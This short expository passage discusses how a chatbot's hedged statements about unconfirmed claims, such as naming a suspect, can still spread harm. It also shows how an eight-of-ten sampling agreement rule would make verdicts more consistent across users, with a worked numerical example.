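Some claims do damage even when they are carefully hedged. If a chatbot tells everyone that "unconfirmed reports name" an innocent person as the suspect in an attack, far more people see the name than if it falsely called that person the suspect in 1% of its replies. Until the police or another accountable source has named a suspect, it would be safer for the chatbot to leave the name out and say that nobody has confirmed the suspect's identity.

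Hedges can also vary between runs. One user may read "probably fake", another "unconfirmed" and a third "possibly real". A company could reduce this variation by using fixed phrases and a fixed rule, such as giving a verdict only when at least eight of ten sampled answers agree. This rule uses the samples more crudely than semantic entropy does. It is close to the majority vote in self-consistency, except that it sometimes gives no verdict.

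If the company applied this rule separately for each of 10,000 users, with shares of 69% and 31%, the chatbot would tell about 3,570 users "fake", 20 "real" and 6,410 "unconfirmed". Only about 0.1% of pairs of users would get opposite verdicts, but in 46% of pairs, one user would get a verdict and the other wouldn't. Applying the rule once and giving everyone the result would remove both kinds of difference until new evidence arrived.
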